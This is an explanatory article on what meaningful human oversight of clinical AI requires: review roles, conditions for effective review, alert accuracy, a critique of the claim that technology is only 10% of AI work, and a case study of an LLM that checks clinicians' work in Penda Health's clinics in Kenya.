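# Human-in-the-loop design for AI in health care: what people do, what the technology does, and what makes the result safe

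## What it means to keep a person in the loop in health care

Human-in-the-loop design means building an automated system so that a person must review or approve what it produces before anything happens. In health care, that person is usually a clinician. The system may be a risk score in an emergency department, a program that reads scans, or a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can read records and write advice, notes or messages. BMJ Future Health (2026) traces the idea to engineering and reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. It also notes that regulators treat programs that read scans as medical devices, but risk scores and general-purpose LLMs are often not regulated at all, so the clinician may be the only check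 on them. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that two thirds of health care professionals in an American Medical Association study had brought AI into their work.

Take one decision. A family physician is about to prescribe ibuprofen for a 71-year-old's sore knee. The patient already takes lisinopril for blood pressure, and a diuretic. A warning from an AI tool appears beside the order: risk of acute kidney injury, consider acetaminophen. The physician can accept the advice, modify it or dismiss it. For her choice to protect the patient, she has to know:

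- what the warning rests on (which drugs, which blood test, and how old the test is);
- whether the medication list is right, since the patient may have stopped the diuretic in the spring;
- how often warnings of this kind turn out to be wrong, and for which patients;
- what else could treat the knee.

The clinician also has to be able to open the lab result, ask the patient, change the order, and overrule the software without a manager's permission, all before the next patient comes in. Otherwise her approval adds little more than a signature. *Development of a hybrid artificial intelligence framework for pharmacotherapy optimization* proposes a system for advice on medicines that would provide some of what she needs. Each recommendation would come with its reasoning and linked evidence, and an uncertainty signal would mark the ones that a clinician should not apply without looking further.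 The clinic would still have to give her time to do that.

### Three arrangements

A human in the loop must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, gives the example of PI-RADSAI, a program that assesses prostate MRI scans for cancer. A radiologist confirms, modifies or rejects the program's assessment, using information about the patient that the program did not have. Decision support, which is software that advises the clinician making the decision, also keeps a human in the loop, as does the kidney warning.

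With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and can step in. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out a string of actions by itself) might find an overdue blood test, order it, book the appointment and text the patient while a nurse watches a list of what it has done. The nurse has more to keep track of than a physician who reads a single recommendation. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, a qualitative study, suggests that she may need to understand the system's current state, the actions it has already taken, its next steps and the conditions for stopping it.

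An autonomous system's output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case. *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care* names two pieces of software that come close: Rejoyn, for symptoms of major depressive disorder, and reSET-O, for opioid use disorder. A clinician prescribes them, and patients then use them largely without clinical monitoring. Both follow a fixed protocol. For open-ended generative chatbots, the article recommends keeping their use within clinician-managed care in the near term.

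Real products don't always fit neatly into one of these categories, and Ong, Merle and colleagues place "autonomous" and "decision support" on a continuum in *Flight rules for clinical AI*. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a prostate MRI tool that rules out some scans and sends uncertain ones to manual review. Users can also override the tool and send a case to a radiologist. The tool is close to autonomous for the scans it rules out, while a radiologist reviews the uncertain ones. It therefore makes more sense to ask which arrangement applies to each case than which applies to the whole product.

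The vocabulary is loose. *Implementation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Translation Into Health Care Practice* lists "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-command" as analogous terms for oversight. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Comprehensive Application of Human Oversight for AI in Clinical Decision Support Tools* calls the first term "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and splits it into four loops. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help to build the tool. The clinical loop covers who prompts the software at the point of care, who receives the output, and whether that person accepts, modifies or overrides it. This is what most people mean by "human in the loop". The governance loop covers decisions about what gets deployed and on what evidence, and the learning loop covers monitoring and updating the model afterwards.

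The human-in-the-loop label has regulatory consequences. AMIA wants the strictest scrutiny for systems that act on their own and observes that people generally see tools that work through a clinician as lower risk. In effect, a product receives less scrutiny because a person reviews its output, which is justified only if that person can review it properly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* reports that the FDA's 2026 guidance on decision support takes a similar view of software that falls outside device regulation, saying that health professionals should be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently and should not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

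### The jobs a person may hold

"In the loop" means that a person has a place in the process, but doesn't specify what that person does. The term covers at least seven jobs, and one patient's case may involve several of them.

1. Gathering the input. Somebody takes the scan, the blood sample or the history, or types the question to the LLM. If the history leaves out a symptom, a reviewer who sees only the output has no way to notice.
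2. Reading independently. The clinician reaches an opinion before seeing the AI's answer and then compares the two. This saves the least time.
3. Confirming. The clinician sees the AI output first and approves or rejects it, as with the kidney warning.
4. Editing. The software drafts and the clinician corrects. *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes this as the most common form in deployed radiology tools: radiologists review and edit the output before it enters the patient's record. With software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* warns that clinicians must catch omissions and shifts of emphasis that the text itself may not reveal.
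5. Handling exceptions. The system deals with clear cases and passes on the rest. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, imagines a bone marrow cell to which a model assigns a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being a precursor B-cell. Software that reports only "plasma cell" hides a near coin-toss that could push a patient toward a diagnosis of multiple myeloma, and chemotherapy. A model that can abstain leaves that cell to a pathologist.
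6. Carrying out the care. Someone has to phone the patient, give the drug or do the biopsy.
7. Auditing afterwards. Someone reviews past outputs and watches for drift, a change in performance as patients, equipment or software change. AuntMinnieEurope's *Ethical AI in radiology* reports a speaker's list of things to track, which includes downtime, processing delays and whether staff use the tool at all.

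The role a person should have in a decision depends mostly on how serious a mistake would be. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests that administrative tasks might need only an audit afterward, while diagnosis and treatment need human control beforehand. For AI-generated exercise advice, *Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare* proposes that a service decide before launch which recommendations it will release with standard safeguards, which a professional must confirm, and which trigger a referral. This seems sensible, but if software does the sorting, it could wrongly mark a risky recommendation for release, and the recommendation would go out without a person reviewing it.

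### Four conditions, and how a review fails each

In a 2026 commentary in npj Digital Medicine, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that involving a clinician does not by itself make oversight meaningful. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes their four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and the practical ability to intervene. A human role is meaningful if it meets all four. Nominal review exists on paper, but nobody can expect it to change outcomes.

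A physician lacks the knowledge she needs if she doesn't know that the kidney warning rests on a blood test from eight months ago. There is some dispute about what kind of knowledge she needs. AMIA asks for transparency about training data and model design, while acknowledging that clinicians train for years in medicine and not in computation. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalyzed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts focused on technical characteristics and performance metrics, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output. The sample is small, but the clinicians' preference fits their job. Ong and colleagues likewise ask for "operational understanding", such as which factors raised a risk score, and caution that overly detailed explanations can produce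 unwarranted trust. Details of the training data are probably more useful to the committee that buys the tool.

Their aviation example shows that failing to meet this one condition can undermine the others. In 2013 the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 had full authority over the aircraft and the controls in front of them, but they relied on an auto-throttle to hold their airspeed and did not realize that they had misconfigured it. The plane became too slow to stay in the air and crashed at San Francisco.

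Time is the easiest condition to check because it takes only arithmetic. If a physician sees 40 warnings a day and each deserves two minutes, she needs an hour and twenty minutes that she probably doesn't have. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?* that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from really questioning algorithmic outputs, so the human in the loop serves more as symbolic reassurance than as protection. That claim is too sweeping to apply to every clinic, since a radiologist with ten minutes per scan has more time to question an output than a physician with 40 warnings a day. But anyone proposing a review step should first calculate whether clinicians would have time for it.

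A reviewer can know that an output is wrong, have time to say so, and still lack the authority to change it. A triage nurse may see that a patient's risk score is far too low, but only a physician, who is in surgery, may change it. The clinicians Mingels and Penders studied reported limited legal and organizational support for responding to errors. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes that institutions write down who reviews, when, with what information and what power to reverse the decision, and how they record it. Without that, the article warns, a checkpoint can satisfy the procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence largely unchanged.

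A person in the loop needs a practical way to intervene. A nurse who monitors the blood-test agent can do little with her authority if the text message went out an hour ago, or if the only way to stop the agent is to file a ticket with the IT department. Under European law, the people who oversee a high-risk system must have both the authority and the technical means to adapt it or switch it off, according to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for health care facilities. Switching it off helps only if care can continue without it, so *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* includes safe working during an outage in its definition of meaningful oversight. Software also makes disagreeing harder than agreeing if "accept" takes one click and "reject" takes a written justification. Gitau asks for interfaces that make disagreement easy.

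Other writers list nearly the same conditions. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* names training, time, access to system information and authority. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, add independence, and the four conditions seem incomplete without it. A physician with knowledge, time, authority and a working "cancel" button may still accept a wrong answer because she saw it before forming her own view. A hospital can use these lists to decide what to look for, but they all come from argument, so they don't show how many errors a well-placed reviewer will catch.

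Proposed remedies also differ. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians, who lack the knowledge and time to vet each recommendation. The Regulatory Review presents his article as a call to reduce their role. Patients may not like that, since *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by the endoscopist necessary. AMIA would keep the clinician in the loop and add institutional monitoring. Price and AMIA agree that a clinician's check is a poor safety plan by itself.

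### What the reviewer is up against, in numbers

How hard the reviewer's job is depends on how often the tool errs, and in which direction. Suppose the prescription tool screens 1,000 orders, of which 20 are dangerous. (The figures are invented.)

| | Dangerous orders | Safe orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No warning | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

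Sensitivity is the share of dangerous orders that get a warning, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of safe orders that get no warning, here 882 of 980, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of warnings that are right, here 18 of 116, or about 16%. About five warnings in six are therefore false alarms, even though sensitivity and specificity are both high.

This is because dangerous orders are rare. If 200 of the 1,000 orders were dangerous and the tool kept the same sensitivity and specificity, it would give 180 correct warnings and 80 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 69%. The same software can therefore be tolerable in a clinic where dangerous orders are common and maddening in one where they are rare.

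Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. The tool in the table is right 90% of the time, but a tool that never warned anybody would be right 98% of the time. Gitau describes the same problem in bone marrow samples, where plasma cells may make up only 1 to 15% of the cells at first assessment. A model can score well by classifying the more common cells correctly while doing badly on the plasma cells, which the diagnosis depends on.

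A physician who reviews only the tool's warnings will miss the two dangerous orders in the "no warning" row. She could correct 98 of the tool's 100 errors, all of them false alarms, and still let through the two that might hurt somebody. To catch those, she would have to check the orders herself, as she did before the tool arrived.

### Habits and surroundings

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. Gitau considers it most dangerous when the reviewer is short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. These conditions are common in hospital work.

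People with alert fatigue pay less attention to alerts because many of them are unhelpful. A physician who has dismissed five false kidney warnings is likely to dismiss a sixth that is real. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* also lists algorithmic aversion, which is rejecting AI advice without good reason. The same person can have all of these problems, for example by trusting an AI that reads scans too much while trusting pop-up alerts too little.

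Workflow is the order in which staff do their tasks, including when they receive the AI output. A kidney warning that appears while the physician is choosing the drug takes a few seconds of her time, but if it reaches her inbox that evening, the patient has already taken the first tablets.

The ecosystem is everything around the clinic that care depends on: staffing, networks, referral capacity, payment, regulation and liability. Suppose the warning is correct and well timed, and the physician agrees with it and wants a new kidney test before prescribing anything. If the nearest laboratory is two hours away and the patient can't pay for the trip, the physician still has to guess how well the patient's kidneys are working.

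## The claim that technology is only a tenth of the work

On February 20, 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Trevor Mundel of the Gates Foundation said he frequently hears that technology is "just 10%" of applying AI and that the rest is people and ecosystems. He added that as soon as people say this, they go back to talking about technology. He thought defining the actual role of humans in the loop would be as important as any technical advance.

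In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Transforming Health Systems with AI From Lab to Last Mile* (2026), Mundel repeats the claim as a common saying and complains that people say it without acting on it. The summary above the transcript presents it instead as a point that the whole panel made. The same page once calls the Novo Nordisk Foundation, one of the funders on the panel, the "No One Artists India Foundation", which suggests that nobody reviewed the text.

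Whether the saying is true depends on what technology is supposed to be a tenth of, and people who repeat it rarely specify.

### Where the number comes from

Mundel gave no source for the claim. It probably comes from the 10-20-70 rule of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. In a 2019 BCG article, Khodabandeh, Fehling and colleagues called it "a good rule of thumb" that AI is 10% about algorithms, 20% about technology and 70% about business process transformation. They drew on a survey of more than 2,500 executives but gave no data for the split.

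In BCG's rule, the 10% covers only algorithms. Another 20% covers data, record systems and networks, which most people would also call technology, so technology's full share is 30%. The saying that Mundel heard reduces it to 10%. If a clinic's internet fails every afternoon, the problem belongs in the 20% that the saying leaves out.

BCG has also used the same three numbers for different quantities. On a page advertising its consulting services, it tells companies to dedicate 10% of their investment to algorithms. In *The AI-First Health Care Provider*, Kellar and Holman (2026) tell hospitals to devote 10% of their effort to algorithms, 20% to data and infrastructure, and 70% to redesigning workflows and roles and getting staff to adopt them. The percentages are shares of AI's impact in the slide deck that accompanies their article, BCG's *AI-First Providers Win the Future* (2026), and shares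 of AI's value in BCG's *What's Driving AI Value* (2026).

The work that takes the most effort may not have the most impact. A hospital might spend most of its effort persuading 300 nurses to use a tool, and still get most of the benefit from a more accurate model. The same round numbers are very unlikely to describe both effort and impact. BCG also sells help with processes, roles and change management, the part to which it assigns 70%. That is a reason to look at the data, though it doesn't make the rule wrong.

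BCG later published survey data in *Where's the Value in AI?* (de Bellefonds, Charanya and colleagues, 2024). In the survey, 1,000 senior executives in ten industries, including health care, rated their own companies on 30 capabilities. BCG then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how strongly each capability was associated with expecting AI to pay off. A company met that standard if the average of its expected cost savings and revenue gains from AI was at least 5%. People and processes accounted for 70% of the estimated importance, technology for 22% and algorithms for 8%.

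This is weaker support for the rule of thumb than it looks, because the outcome is what executives expected to gain, and the same executives rated the capabilities. The bigger problem is how BCG grouped the capabilities. Two count as algorithms and seven as technology. If the chart covers all 30, the other 21, or 70%, count as people and processes. If every capability had mattered equally, the split would then have been 70% people and processes, 23% technology and 7% algorithms, which is almost what BCG found. Model quality alone scored 4.9%, about the same as AI talent at 5.1%.

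Some of BCG's sorting is debatable, too. Its people group includes guardrails for AI models, data governance and the adoption of emerging technologies. If those three moved to technology, the share for people and processes would fall from 70% to about 56%.

The same report's chart of 17 challenges that companies face has the same problem. Eleven of the challenges, about two thirds, concern people and processes, and they received about two thirds of all mentions. The average challenge was about equally common in each of the three groups, cited by between 45% and 47% of executives.

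None of this shows that technology should get more than a tenth or that people should get less than 70%. Anyone who has watched a hospital replace its record system may well find 70% plausible. But the surveys can't determine the right split, and they contain very little information about patients.

### Effort, cost, benefit and variation

Counting hours could test the claim that technology is a tenth of the effort, but the result would depend on whose hours are counted. A hospital that buys a finished product spends little time on the algorithm because the vendor's engineers have already built it. Algorithms might take up 2% of the hospital's hours but 40% of the hours worked by everyone involved. The vendor's share of the total shrinks as more hospitals use the product, because each one has to train its own staff.

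The claim has a similar problem when applied to cost. In the slide deck, BCG presents RadNet, a large American chain of imaging centers, as a model of what redesign can do. RadNet invested roughly $800 million and spent about a third of it, $270 million, on buying Gleamer, a radiology AI company. That price also covered staff and customers, so it is a poor measure of what algorithms cost, but it is hard to reconcile with advice to put 10% of investment into them. A rural clinic that pays for a subscription would divide its spending very differently.

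The reviewer's time is the easiest cost to leave out. At two minutes each, 40 warnings a day take about 293 hours over 220 working days, which the software company's invoices don't include. A hospital that wants a meaningful human role has to pay for those hours or take them from other work.

Benefit is what patients gain compared with what would have happened otherwise. This meaning of "work" matters most for safety, and it is the hardest to divide between people and technology.

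The claim can also be about variation between sites. Suppose ten clinics run identical software, and it helps 10 patients in the worst clinic and 30 in the best. Because the software is the same everywhere, the difference comes entirely from staffing, workflow and referrals. Technology then accounts for 0% of the variation, even though all ten clinics might lose the whole benefit if the vendor switched the software off.

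Many people with field experience probably have this in mind. They visit many sites with similar tools and see that the people differ. At another session of the summit, Zameer Brey described a tool whose "AI assist" button came at the end of the visit, after the clinician had written the notes and the prescription and counseled the patient. By then, nobody wanted to press it. The developers moved the button earlier and the results changed, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Catalyzing Global Investment in AI for Health* (2026). Brey gave no figures, though researchers have measured such changes with an LLM in Kenyan clinics. He thought that investors had concentrated on whether the model and the product work, and had neglected how a tool fits into care and whether health improves.

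### Why the share of benefit has no single value

Take 100 patients who have early kidney disease and don't know it. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Software flags some of them, clinicians act on some of the flags, and the health system can treat some of the patients whose clinicians acted. So:

patients helped = patients at risk × share flagged × share of flags acted on × share for whom care can be delivered

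Suppose the software flags 80% of 100 patients, clinicians act on 40% of the flags, and half of those patients can get treatment. Then 100 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 16 patients are better off.

The clinic is considering two improvements. A better model would flag 95% of the patients and bring the number helped to 19. A better workflow, with timely warnings and staff who have time to read them, would raise the share of flags that staff act on to 70% and bring the number helped to 28. Making both improvements would bring it to 33.25.

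The total gain is 17.25 patients, but the separate gains, 3 and 12, add up to only 15. The other 2.25 exist because the better workflow also acts on the additional flags from the better model. They belong to neither improvement alone, so the technology's share depends on which one the clinic makes first:

- If the model comes first, it adds 3 patients, or 17% of the total gain.
- If the workflow comes first, the model then adds 5.25 patients, or 30%.

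One fair way to divide the gain is to average technology's contribution over the two orders, which economists call the Shapley value. Technology's share is then 4.125 patients, about 24% of the gain.

That figure holds only for this clinic. Another clinic might have attentive staff and a weak model that flags just 30% of the patients. Clinicians there already act on 80% of the flags, and half the patients can get treatment, as before. A new model would flag 90% of the patients, while a better workflow would lead clinicians to act on 90% of the flags.

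| | Before | Better model only | Better workflow only | Both | Technology's average share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with neglected flags | 16 | 19 | 28 | 33.25 | 24% |
| Clinic with a weak model | 12 | 36 | 13.5 | 40.5 | 89% |

Someone who had worked only in the second clinic could report that technology is nine tenths of the work. The formula is the same in both clinics, but the steps have different amounts of room to improve. The new model triples the share of patients flagged in the second clinic but raises it by less than a fifth in the first.

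One can also consider the whole benefit instead of the improvement. The software helps nobody if it flags nobody, if clinicians ignore every flag, or if no patient can get treatment. Each step is necessary for all 16 patients to benefit, so 100% of the benefit could be attributed to each step.

The formula counts some patients whom clinicians would have found without software, and a fair estimate of benefit would subtract them. The steps also affect each other. A vendor can usually raise the share of patients flagged by lowering the threshold for a warning, but this also produces more false alarms. Suppose the first clinic does this and flags 95% of its patients, but its tired staff now act on only 30% of the flags. It helps 14.25 patients, fewer than the original 16, even though the tool is more sensitive.

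### When staff can handle only so many warnings

The last step in the formula is a percentage, but a clinic usually has a fixed number of appointments. If the first clinic has 16 treatment places, it still helps only 16 patients with either the better workflow or the better model, even though the better model produces more correct flags. The clinic would have to hire a nurse or open another session before either improvement could help more patients.

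A family doctor interviewed for *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management* made the same point about already struggling practices, saying that if they have no capacity to deal with the information, "then it just is another burden." A manager of services for older people added that general practices are independent contractors. Nobody there thought the tools were a bad idea, but extra work meant negotiating over pay. This is an ecosystem problem that changes to the screen will not fix.

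Figures from real patient records show how much capacity can matter. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* presents a model that uses the first six hours of an intensive care stay to predict who will die within 30 days. In MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, staff would have to review 37 of every 100 patients to find 90% of the deaths. If they had time to review only 10, they would find 52%. So for every 100 patients, of whom about 11 died, the smaller team finds five or six and the larger one finds nine or ten, with exactly the same model. (Finding a patient who is likely to die is of course not the same as saving them.)

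The model did worse in eICU-CRD, a database from many American hospitals. To find 90% of the deaths there, staff would have to review 75 patients in every 100, which is impractical, according to the study. If they reviewed 10 in every 100, they would find 34% of the deaths, or about three patients.

These results suggest that limited capacity can also be a reason to care more about the model, though people usually cite it as a reason to care less. If a team can review only ten patients, a better ranking could include more of those who go on to die among the ten, without adding to the team's hours.

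A hospital can work some of this out before it installs anything. Taseen and Ethier (2021), in *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, built a decision model of an alert system meant to prompt clinicians to discuss goals of care with hospital patients near the end of life. They compared how useful four methods of identifying these patients would be to clinicians, which is different from comparing how well the methods predict.

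*Quantifying the Impact of Capacity Constraints in Economic Evaluations* describes a related method from health economics that isn't specific to AI. Analysts first estimate whether a treatment would be worth its cost if capacity were unlimited. They then identify the bottlenecks, quantify them, add them to the model and see how much the estimate changes. The paper's example is a lung cancer drug for patients with a particular mutation, but the approach would suit an AI tool that depends on follow-up tests. A hospital could use the method to compare buying a better AI model with hiring another nurse.

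### What a good workflow can't fix

The best argument against the 10% claim is that a poor model limits what the rest of the work can achieve. If the software flags only 20 of the 100 kidney patients, even perfect staff with unlimited appointments will have to find the other 80 without it.

A good workflow can even make a poor model more harmful. The invented prescription tool gave 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones. If physicians act on 40% of each, they fix about 7 dangerous orders and needlessly change about 39 safe ones. If coaching raises the figure to 70%, they fix 5 or 6 more dangerous orders but needlessly change about 29 more safe ones. Hospitals have had this kind of trouble with sepsis alerts.

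Clinicians are in the loop to tell good warnings from bad ones, which they can do only if they have the knowledge and time. A worse model therefore needs a better reviewer. A hospital that buys cheap software and plans to rely on its staff has moved the work to them and should budget for it.

Staff also can't assume that a new tool beats what they already have. In the eICU-CRD data, *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* also compares the new model with APACHE IVa, an established score of how ill an intensive care patient is. Given one patient who died and one who survived, APACHE IVa ranked the one who died as higher risk about 87% of the time, against 72% for the new model. It was also more useful at every threshold the study examined. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because APACHE IVa uses 24 hours of information and the new model uses six. A unit that needs to decide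 within six hours can't wait for APACHE IVa, but if the decision can wait until the next day, the unit would do better with APACHE IVa than with the new model, however well its staff were trained to use the new one.

Some errors are also much easier to prevent with software than by urging doctors to be careful. Mundel's session had opened with a demonstration by Vikalp Sahni of EkaCare, an Indian health technology company, in which a doctor prescribed amoxicillin for a 65-year-old woman with diabetes and a wound on her foot. The electronic record warned that she was allergic to it, and the doctor switched to clindamycin. Doctors could catch this without help by checking every allergy list, but they sometimes forget. The warning works only if somebody has recorded the allergy.

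Brey wanted a much stricter standard for health care of zero risk of error. Nobody could meet that standard in diagnosis, where good doctors regularly disagree. It makes more sense for a narrow check, such as never suggesting a drug on the patient's allergy list, because developers can write the check as a fixed rule and test it.

Mundel himself took the technology seriously. He worried that AI would be blamed for harming a patient even if the people using it were at fault, and that this would set back the whole field. He compared it to self-driving cars, where one fatal accident can endanger an entire program even if the cars drive better than people. He therefore thought that a slower approach might lead to faster progress overall.

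### What the funders want to measure

At the same session, the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation announced a joint program called Evidence for AI in Health. ICTworks and Africa Solutions Media Hub put its size at $60 million. Charlotte Watts of Wellcome said that plenty of studies show promise, but only a handful of rigorous randomized trials assess AI tools as health systems actually use them. She had also heard anecdotes of AI tools that met obstacles in the surrounding system and never delivered the promised benefits.

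The funding terms in J-PAL's *Request for Proposals* (2026) reflect Mundel's complaint. J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials of social programs, runs the initiative with the African Population and Health Research Center. The initiative funds evaluations of tools that help frontline health workers make decisions in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia, but it doesn't fund developing or training models. There must already be evidence that a tool is accurate, and the funders won't consider chatbots that are separate from health workers' normal routines.

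Grants of up to $1 million fund research on whether staff use tools at an early stage of deployment, how the tools fit the workflow and whether they are safe. Grants of up to $3 million fund large studies of the tools' effects on health and the health system. The funders want evidence on consultation time, workload, referrals and additional costs, and on why a tool succeeded or failed. Those are most of the quantities that the 10% claim combines. Applications closed on April 1, 2026, and J-PAL expected to send the first notices in June.

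Even a good trial of this kind may not reveal technology's share. Comparing clinics with and without a tool shows what the tool and its workflow achieve together. To fill in a row of the table above, researchers would need four groups of clinics: one with the existing software and ordinary support, one with better software, one with better support, and one with both. The ban on funding model development wouldn't rule this out, since researchers could compare two finished products. But this design would need many more clinics than a simple comparison, and the answer would apply only to places that start from about the same point.

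## An LLM that checks clinicians' work in Kenyan clinics

Vyonne Njeri is a clinical officer in Nairobi. Clinical officers train for three years, spend a fourth as supervised interns, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes one of her patients, a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. Then a suggestion to check his heart appeared in a yellow box on her screen, because his heart rate was high. She listened again, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

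The box came from AI Consult, an LLM tool in the electronic record of Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. In most systems with a human in the loop, software produces something and a clinician checks it. With AI Consult, the clinician does the work, the LLM checks it and comments, and the clinician alone decides whether to change the patient's care. She forms her own opinion before she sees the LLM's, which should give her some protection against automation bias.

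### When clinicians had to ask

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. Clinicians clicked a button in the record and chose the kind of feedback they wanted, such as a short summary or a management plan. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, report that 99.5% of clinicians' ratings of its answers were positive. But clinicians clicked the button in only 4% of visits at first, rising to 47% over eight months. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, put the share at about 60%, presumably at a later date.

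Obong'o's team also gathered the views of 42 staff at eight of the clinics. Some clinicians used the tool for many tasks, but others used it only for complex or unclear cases and skipped it when a case looked familiar. The researchers suspect that these clinicians were overconfident. A clinician who doesn't know she is making a mistake has no reason to press a button for help, just as Njeri would have had no reason to ask for help with a cold.

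Seven people recalled being skeptical or afraid at first, including fears that the software would replace them. Training and support from colleagues helped. Thirteen said the tool saved them time they would have spent getting a second opinion, and one said they no longer had to walk from room to room to find a colleague. Nine thought it could make consultations longer. Staff also complained about unreliable internet and about recommendations for drugs they couldn't get in Kenya or tests their clinics didn't do. The LLM once mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

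Clinicians often didn't act on the LLM's advice, even when they had asked for it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had requested the longest form of feedback. In 62% of these visits, the clinician changed nothing in response. In 362 visits, clinicians went ahead with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the LLM.

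The LLM gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%). Clinicians followed it fully or partly in 67 of these visits and caught the error in the other 48 (42%). Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

This gap may come largely from clinicians' reluctance to change a plan, rather than a preference for bad advice. When the researchers reviewed the 37 most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as the LLM endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician can follow advice like that by doing nothing, while good advice usually requires her to change something. Endorsing a mistake is still a safety problem because it makes the clinician more confident in it.

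### Putting the check inside the visit

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a version of the tool that runs in the background of every visit. It checks the record at five stages: the vital signs and main complaint, the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis, and the treatment. Each check returns one of three colors.

- Green is a tick, meaning that the LLM has found no problem.
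- Yellow is a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up about a serious safety concern. The clinician has to acknowledge it before she can continue, but she can then leave her decision as it was.

Korom, who is Penda's chief medical officer, and his coauthors describe how much work it took to make the check usable. They first tried running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Penda moved the check to the moment when the clinician finishes typing in a field and clicks elsewhere. This caused a new problem, because acknowledging a red alert also counted as leaving a field. The LLM would then check a half-written note, find it incomplete and produce another red alert. Engineers found this loop in testing and removed it.

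Penda also had to decide what deserved a red alert. Missing vital signs did, since they are critical to choosing tests and making a diagnosis. The LLM also flagged details missing from patients' histories. These were reasonable to ask for, but collecting them all would have meant taking far longer histories than anyone at Penda did, so the team relaxed the threshold for flagging them. The team also stopped the tool from flagging a missing blood pressure in children's records, since Penda doesn't routinely measure it in children. Penda made most of these changes by rewriting the instructions and examples in the prompt.

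Without the green tick, clinicians couldn't tell whether the LLM had found nothing or hadn't finished, so they waited in case an alert appeared. Speed mattered for the same reason. Penda chose GPT-4o, a fast model, because it judged that a quick answer mattered more than the better reasoning of slower models. Responses still became slow once all the clinics were using the tool at the same time. Testing had not revealed this problem, and staff discovered it by sitting in with clinicians at every site. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

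Some of Penda's clinicians were used to writing their notes after the patient had left, so even a fast alert could appear when the patient was already collecting the wrong medicine. Penda coached them to write during the visit and to wait for the check before moving on. These changes are hard to classify as work on technology or on workflow, because engineers wrote the code that moved the check but had to learn from clinicians where to put it.

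### Fewer errors in the notes

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. Korom's team analyzed 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. (That total is probably a typing error. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives 20,859 visits with the tool, but the paper gives 20,589, which would make the total 39,579. The difference is too small to matter.)

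A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, which began on March 1, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

Those figures also imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, a worthwhile improvement that still left errors common. Even when the LLM's last check of the treatment was green, physicians found a treatment error in about a third of visits. These percentages are rough because the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error.

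The median visit also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Most of the difference came from visits in which the LLM ran many checks. Njeri's team sees five or six patients an hour, which leaves 10 to 12 minutes for each, so an extra three minutes would be hard to fit in.

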